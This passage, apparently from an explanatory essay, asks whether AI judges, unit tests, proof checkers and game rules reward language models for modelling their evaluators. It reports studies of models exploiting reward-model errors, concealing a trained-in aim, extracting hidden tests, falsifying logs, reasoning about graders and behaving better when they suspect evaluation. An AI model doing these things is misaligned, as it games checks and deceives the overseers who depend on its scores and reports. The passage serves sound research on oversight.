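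None of these experiments compared the sycophancy of a model trained on AI feedback with that of the same model trained on human feedback. Bai and colleagues made this comparison only for harmfulness. The three judges preferred effusive agreement, which suggests that AI feedback could produce more sycophancy by default, but the results for different instructions suggest that a developer can raise or lower the rate somewhat.

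### Learning an evaluator's errors from documents

A system can learn a judge's weaknesses by trial and error, but it might also read about them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would act on weaknesses it knew only from text.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. Two examples were preferring recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these errors, including research abstracts, company memos and a food blog. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that really had those 47. They gave it no examples of exploiting the other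 five and no reward for doing so.

Reading the documents barely changed the model's behaviour. But once the researchers started rewarding it for exploiting the 47 errors, it began to exploit the other five too. One of these was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model started ending its poems that way.

The model also responded to errors it had only read about. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models score answers higher for containing code blocks, even needless ones, and asked about a different article on solar panels. In one case the model put its answer in a code block. To check that it wasn't just copying any preference it read about, the researchers also tried articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The model followed the preferences attributed to reward models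 more often than those attributed to other groups, and this difference was close to zero before the reward training.

The model used information about its evaluator in cases where no reward had taught it what to do, which a collection of 47 habits wouldn't explain. A version trained without the documents but with the same reward training exploited the remaining errors much less. Reward training taught the system to use the model of its evaluator that it had learned from the documents.

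This supports one part of Cotra's account, in which a system learns about its evaluators from text and applies that knowledge to new cases. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would have this result, because the researchers deliberately trained the aim into the model. They stated each error plainly in many documents and then rewarded the model for exploiting nearly all of them. Real errors are less clear-cut, and real training also rewards good answers. Still, studies like the one by Lukassen and colleagues describe the biases of real judges in plain language, and later models may well train on them.

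The model also learned about reward models rather than people. Knowing what people like would not have helped it find these errors, since hardly anyone wants chocolate in every recipe. A system can therefore become very good at predicting its evaluator without learning anything about the human raters behind it.

Such an aim can also be hard to find just by talking to the model. The researchers trained the model to conceal its aim and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the training data found the documents about reward models. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed to find the aim after more than 70 hours of work.

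### Expecting a person or a program

AI systems may behave differently when they expect a machine to judge them. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a research update from 2026, describes an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one said that a script would verify the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it. The researchers averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of prompt to get a direction, which they added or subtracted while the model worked on other tasks.

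When the researchers steered the model towards a human grader, it was more sycophantic on three benchmarks, although they have less confidence in these early results than in the others. It was also more willing to give a better answer that would score lower under a flawed grading rule. Steering towards an automated grader made it more likely to take a lethal action in a simulated scenario and to seek power in a text adventure. It also chose more answers that it recognized as false on a test of common misconceptions. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the question looked like trivia, and that trivia tests often count the popular misconception as correct.

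The prompts differed in two ways, however. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the human judged it more generally. A commenter separated the two by writing prompts in which either a person or a machine assessed either correctness or overall quality. The results for gentle steering were:

| What the direction represented | Lethal action, steering one way and the other | Reward-hacking measure, same order |
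|---|---|---|
| Human judging quality, or machine checking correctness | 54%, 88% | 13, 23 |
| Only human or machine | 72%, 72% | 12, 23 |
| Only quality or correctness | 56%, 78% | 18, 15 |
| Random direction | 66%, 72% | 18, 17 |

The lethal actions seem to depend on what the grader rewards, while reward hacking seems to depend on who the grader is. With stronger steering, even the random direction changed the rates of harmful action by more than 40 points, so for those actions only the results from weaker steering mean much. The commenter didn't repeat the sycophancy tests. The extra sycophancy could come from a belief that people reward agreement, or from a warmer style that the word "human" brings out.

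The researchers doubt that the model was working out what each grader wanted. It is hard to see why a script would reward killing someone, and they suspect instead that the prompts activate different learned patterns of behaviour. They tested only one small model, and steering can produce effects that no realistic prompt would. An AI judge also differs from both a script and a person, so the results may not apply to it. The researchers mention early signs that the model distinguishes an AI reward model from a grading script, but they haven't yet reported the details.

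### When replacing the rater helps

Replacing a human rater with an AI judge can separately change how much a system gains by predicting its evaluator and how much knowledge of people helps it make those predictions. Suppose again that a rater is wrong about 100 questions in 1,000, and that all of a judge's errors are predictable. The other numbers are invented.

| Evaluator | Errors shared with the rater | Errors of its own | Most a system can gain by predicting it |
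|---|---|---|---|
| The human rater | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| An exact copy of the rater | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A judge with time and reliable sources | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A judge with a weakness for tone and flattery | 20 | 150 | 170 |

The exact copy leaves both unchanged. A reward model trained on raters' choices and a judge told to pick whatever people would like best come closest to such a copy.

The judge with good sources lowers both. This is most plausible where it can check an answer against an outside source, such as the full passage or a trusted reference, and where it is instructed to correct the user's mistakes. Extra time alone isn't enough, as the reasoning judges showed.

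With the last judge, a system gains more from predicting the evaluator but less from knowing what people believe. Knowing about people would help a system predict only 20 of the judge's 170 errors. For the rest, it would have to learn about the judge, either by trial and error or by reading about it. Flattery is a partial exception because the judge favors it, as people do, but a system can flatter without knowing anything about the person it is talking to.

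A developer can't tell which of these judges they have by checking how often it agrees with people on ordinary answers, because training produces very different answers. A better check would be to have people with plenty of time and access to the facts evaluate the answers that the judge scored highest late in training.

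## Rewards from tests, proof checkers and games

A program that runs code against tests, or compares an answer with a stored one, has no beliefs and cannot be flattered. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reinforcement learning on language models has worked best with checks of this kind, mainly in coding and mathematics.

Rewards from tests, proof checkers and games might remove the gain from knowing human psychology. They might also remove the gain from modelling the evaluator, so that a system could score well only by doing the task well. That is a much stronger claim, because a system can learn to exploit a program without knowing anything about people.

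### A board game learned from its rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without training on any human games. It started with random parameters and only the rules of each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

AlphaZero plays both sides of each game. For every position, the network outputs a probability for each move, $p$, and a prediction of the final result, $v$. A search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations, and produces an improved set of move probabilities, $\pi$. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, $z$, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, training then minimizes

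$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p$$

The first part of the training loss gets smaller as the network predicts results better, and the second part gets smaller as its move probabilities get closer to those from the search. The improved network plays the next games. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

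Knowing about people would not have helped AlphaZero in training, because it played against itself and the rules determined the result. A trap that would fool a nervous grandmaster earned nothing if AlphaZero found the reply.

AlphaZero has an evaluator model, because $v$ predicts the score it will receive. But the score only records who won, so predicting it better means understanding chess better. The rules never count a lost game as a win, so premise 2 of the selection argument, that the evaluator sometimes approves of a bad output, is false here. Both claims therefore hold for AlphaZero.

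If the programmer coding the rules of chess for AlphaZero forgot that a king can't castle out of check, AlphaZero would probably discover the illegal move through self-play and build strategies around it. It could do this by trial and error, without any information about the programmer.

AlphaZero also independently discovered the 12 most common human openings and played each of them frequently during training. It found them because they are good moves, not by learning from people, so behaviour that resembles ours is weak evidence that a system has a model of humans. What AlphaZero learned was also specific to each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well.

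### Proofs and the people who state them

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Sounding confident or agreeing with the reader doesn't help. When an AI system writes such a proof for a famous conjecture, mathematicians can accept it without finding it persuasive, as long as they trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

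People write the statement to be proved, and they can get it wrong. Suppose a developer wants a system to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A correct formal version states that for every number $n$, there is a prime $p$ larger than $n$ such that $p+2$ is also prime. If the developer leaves out "larger than $n$", the pair 3 and 5 is enough to prove the statement. The checker will correctly accept this proof, because it establishes what the developer wrote.

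When a formal statement is missing a condition, a system can score well without doing what the developer wanted. It could use knowledge about people to find the loophole, for instance by checking first for the conditions that mathematicians most often forget. But the system has the whole statement, so it will find the same loophole if it tries easy proofs first, and knowing why the condition is missing adds very little.

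A loophole also matters most when the intended theorem is too hard for the system. If the system can prove the intended theorem, that proof usually proves the weaker statement too, so the loophole earns no extra reward. The exceptions are statements that the mistake has made false, because the checker won't accept any proof of them unless it has a bug.

### Unit tests and the programmers who write them

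A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. Suppose a system has to write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and it can't see the tests. Programmers tend to test small numbers, so they might choose 1, 2, 9, 17, 91 and 97. A function that only checks whether larger numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 can pass these tests, because it can get every number up to 120 right. But it will wrongly classify 121, which is 11 times 11, as prime.

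Unit tests can give wrong results, and predicting when they will can take some knowledge of people. A system trained on millions of test files can predict that programmers usually test an empty list and rarely test a list with a million entries. This is a model of human habits, though a narrow one that includes nothing about politics or flattery.

Incomplete tests still affect training differently from a mistaken rater. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 programming tasks and can properly solve 700 of them. If the tests accept every correct program, it passes those 700. By guessing which cases the tests cover, it might pass another 100 with programs that fail on other inputs. The table compares this system with one that can solve every task.

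| What the tests get wrong | System that can solve 700 tasks | System that can solve all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Guessing the tests gains nothing | Guessing the tests gains nothing |
| They accept some wrong programs | Guessing gains up to 100 passes | Guessing gains nothing |
| They reject some correct programs | Guessing can gain passes even on tasks it can solve | Guessing can gain passes |

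A rater who is wrong about 100 questions will mark down a system that answers them all correctly. Tests that are incomplete but not wrong still pass every correct solution, so a more capable system has less to gain from exploiting them, apart from saving effort. But a system learns little from tasks it always solves. Much of its learning comes from tasks it sometimes fails, where guessing what the tests check can still raise its reward.

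The last row of the table is closer to the case of the mistaken rater. A test might require an error message to read "invalid input" when the instructions never mention that wording. A correct program with a different message would fail, so the reward directly favours modelling whoever wrote the test and guessing what they had in mind.

### Reading the tests instead of guessing them

A system that can run code may be able to find or change the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, described several cases in 2025. In some, AI agents assigned to fix bugs in real software found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

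That last result is compatible with the idea that capable systems have less to gain from cheating, because the tasks in these benchmarks are impossible for any system. The benchmarks measure how willing and able a model is to cheat when honest work can't succeed.

METR (2026) gives examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model with the most detected cheating in its tests. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

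GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made its abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

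These methods of cheating require knowledge of software and of where an evaluation might keep its answers, but almost no knowledge of human psychology. Replacing a human rater with a test suite can therefore remove most of what a model gains from understanding people, while still leaving it much to gain from understanding the evaluator.

### Reasoning about hidden tests and watchers

Some models also reason about how someone might check their work. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied this in o3 during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. It defines *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game.

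In one scenario, the model was given an impossible programming task. It considered whether "hidden tests" might run after it submitted its work, and whether they would catch its way around the requirements. In another, where it could falsify a log, it guessed that the scoring might use a language model to judge how believable its answer was, or might check for certain keywords.

The researchers ran a set of alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception, on checkpoints from this stage. The share of samples in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 per cent early on to 20.6 per cent by the end, although it had not trained on alignment tasks. On difficult engineering tasks, it never mentioned alignment tests, but other reasoning about grading and oversight increased there too.

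In the scenario with the log, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase doesn't seem to be because later checkpoints wrote more. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there, so its actions changed as well as its written reasoning.

The researchers found no significant improvement after training in how well the model could tell real transcripts from evaluations when asked directly. They suggest that the model may have become more inclined to think about being tested without becoming better at detecting it. This fits the experiments with implanted beliefs, where the later checkpoint of o3 made much more use of the same information about its grader.

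How much the model reasoned about being tested also depended on which scores would prevent its deployment. In one scenario, it took a test after learning that a score above a threshold would prevent deployment, and its reasoning about the evaluation increased during training. This reasoning didn't increase in a version where a score *below* the threshold would prevent deployment, although the model was told in both versions that it was being evaluated.

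Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training tasks, as far as the researchers could observe, so it can't be the main reason the model learned to think about graders. Thinking about graders may also help with honest work. For example, a programmer who wonders whether a hidden test covers an empty list may write code that handles one.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't specify what graded the tasks in this stage. Training for capabilities relies heavily on automatic checks, so the results suggest that automatic rewards don't stop a language model from thinking about its evaluator. The study had no matching run with human raters, so it doesn't show that automatic rewards cause more of this thinking than human feedback would.

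### What safety training changed

The released version of o3 had also been through safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared it with the last checkpoint from the earlier stage and found that the change in the share of samples with metagaming varied widely between scenarios.

| Scenario | Before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can claim to have finished an impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
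| The model can falsify a log to hide readings above a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| A high test score would prevent the model's deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the scenario with the log, misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of samples. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Misbehaviour increased from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent in the scenario where a high score would prevent deployment.

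It is unsurprising that some metagaming remained after safety training. The training rewards good behaviour, and a model can behave well by predicting what the grader will reward. If it predicts wrongly, learning to predict the grader a little better may be easier than learning a different reason to behave well.

Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use. In recent samples, the researchers confirmed it in about 1 in 10,000 internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 3 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's replies to the public. These samples came from newer models than o3, so the difference can't be attributed to the setting alone. A model might also think about oversight without writing it down.

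The researchers stress that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm". They study it because a model would need such reasoning to get around monitoring, and because a model that behaves well only when it expects to be checked may behave badly at other times. The reasoning is also unclear evidence of a model's aims. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* includes a comment from one of the people who examined o3. Many readers of o3's reasoning had concluded that the model was just seeking reward, but the commenter thinks the right interpretation is that "we can't tell what it is".

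### Later models

Newer models cheat less on some tests. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company gave models very hard hacking problems and placed an easier target nearby that they weren't allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI didn't train Astra on this test, but it did penalize cheating on other tasks during training.

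Although Astra cheated less, its reasoning often raised the possibility that these problems were impossible on purpose. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored higher than the older model on broader metagaming in some settings and lower in others. OpenAI also saw metagaming increase slightly during Astra's training, though this varied by dataset.

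Evaluation awareness probably doesn't account for all of Astra's better behaviour. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, Astra still took about 57 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions. But this only excludes cases where the models wrote down their awareness, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had warned that later models that showed far fewer faults might have learned to avoid detection. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's system card for its newer models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of evaluation awareness.

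*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether telling Anthropic's models about an evaluation changes their behaviour. The experiment used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one sentence telling them that the task was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave. The sentence reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, but cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

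Fable 5.1's cheating looks more like a habit, since it hardly changed when the model learned something about its evaluator. Fable 5.2 seems to have used the information. To do so, it would have had to reason about people, inferring that someone who builds a benchmark of behaviour probably disapproves of cheating. But the sentence may simply have reminded the model of rules about good conduct. The test covered one change to one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

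OpenAI has also published examples of an internal model reasoning about its own training during reinforcement learning. In some, the model inferred from its own behaviour what training had rewarded. If it tended to add warnings, for instance, it could guess that a grader had rewarded them. A system that reasons this way could learn about an evaluator that no document describes.

### What a task reveals about the person who set it

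Even a perfect check can reward some knowledge of people, because a task contains information about whoever set it. Kumar and Garrabrant expect abstract puzzles to reveal more about their designers if the designers have tuned them to represent problems that people care about.

People who write exam questions like neat answers. Suppose a system trains on physics problems, and a program compares its answers with stored ones. Nine in ten of the correct answers are whole numbers, but only three in ten of the system's wrong answers are. Getting a whole number therefore triples the odds that the system's answer is right, while getting anything else divides them by seven. A system that has learned this pattern can use it to decide when to recheck its work.

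Exam writers tend to choose numbers that come out neatly. This is a small fact about people, and a system can learn it even when the evaluator never makes an error. It helps the system give *correct* answers, so it doesn't produce the conflict between approval and truth that the selection argument depends on. But it would be useless for a real bridge or molecule, where no one has chosen the numbers to come out neatly. If the system relied on it, scores on exam questions would overstate the system's ability at physics.

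Stored answers can also be wrong. If the person who wrote the answer key made a common mistake, a system that predicts the mistake scores higher than one that answers correctly. The program that compares the answers adds no bias of its own, but it still rewards the error, as a mistaken rater would.

Information about the designer can also matter when a task seems impossible. A model that considers whether the designer made the task impossible on purpose is reasoning about another person's intentions. A test of honesty and a mistake call for different responses, so the model may try to work out which one it faces. Some metagaming therefore involves modeling people, even when a program assigns the score. But these people are evaluation designers, and predicting them takes very different knowledge from predicting what a user wants to hear.

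Automatic rewards therefore remove nearly all of the gain from knowing human psychology for games and proofs, but only part of it for tests and answer keys. A system can still gain from modelling the evaluator under any check that it can pass without doing the task.

### Work that no program can check

For most tasks people want done, a program can't verify success the way it can verify checkmate. It can confirm that a condolence letter has fewer than 200 words, but not that the letter will comfort its recipient. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that models trained heavily with verifiable rewards still undergo large amounts of RLHF.

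Developers can try to turn a vague task into one that a program can score. But if they reward a transit design for short journeys and low costs, it may have no lifts for passengers in wheelchairs. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that explicit objectives usually leave out something people care about, and that it is hard to see how a system could fill the gaps without modelling people. They also ask what anyone would do with a system that was superb at a well-defined task such as proving theorems, since someone would still have to decide which theorems would make the future better.

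One paper suggests that some safety methods designed around human feedback could work with a "purely algorithmic, independent system" in place of the person. A unit test suite is purely algorithmic, but it isn't fully independent of people, because a programmer chose every case in it.

Developers can also train one product with several evaluators. A coding assistant may learn to write code from unit test results and to describe its work from the ratings of people or an AI judge. If it has learned from the tests to write code that only looks finished, the raters may reward it for describing that code convincingly. Automatic checks remove the pressure to please people, but only for the part of the work the checks score.

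The table below compares the evaluators. Its last column describes the knowledge a system would need to exploit their errors. A language model will already have learned much more about people than this from pretraining, whatever evaluator its developer chooses.

| Evaluator | Predictable errors | What a system must know to exploit them | How much of this is about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Shared misconceptions, a preference for agreement, faults the rater can't see | What people believe and like, and what the rater can check | Most of it, although a simple habit of agreeing needs very little |
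| Reward model | Many of the raters' errors, and quirks from the data and fitting | What raters tend to choose, and where the model departs from them | Much of it |
| AI judge | A weakness for certain tones, flattery or misleading formats, and gaps in its instructions | How the judge reacts, and what its instructions reward | Some of it, because the judge learned from human text |
| Stored answers | Mistakes in the answer key | Which mistakes the author was likely to make | Most of it, but a good key has few mistakes |
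| Unit tests | Untested cases, and requirements missing from the instructions | Where to find the tests, or what programmers usually test | Almost none if the system can read the tests, and some if it has to guess them |
| Proof checker | Theorems that someone stated wrongly, and rare software bugs | The formal statement, or the checker's code | Almost none |
| Rules of a game | None, unless the program has a bug | Which moves the program wrongly allows | None |
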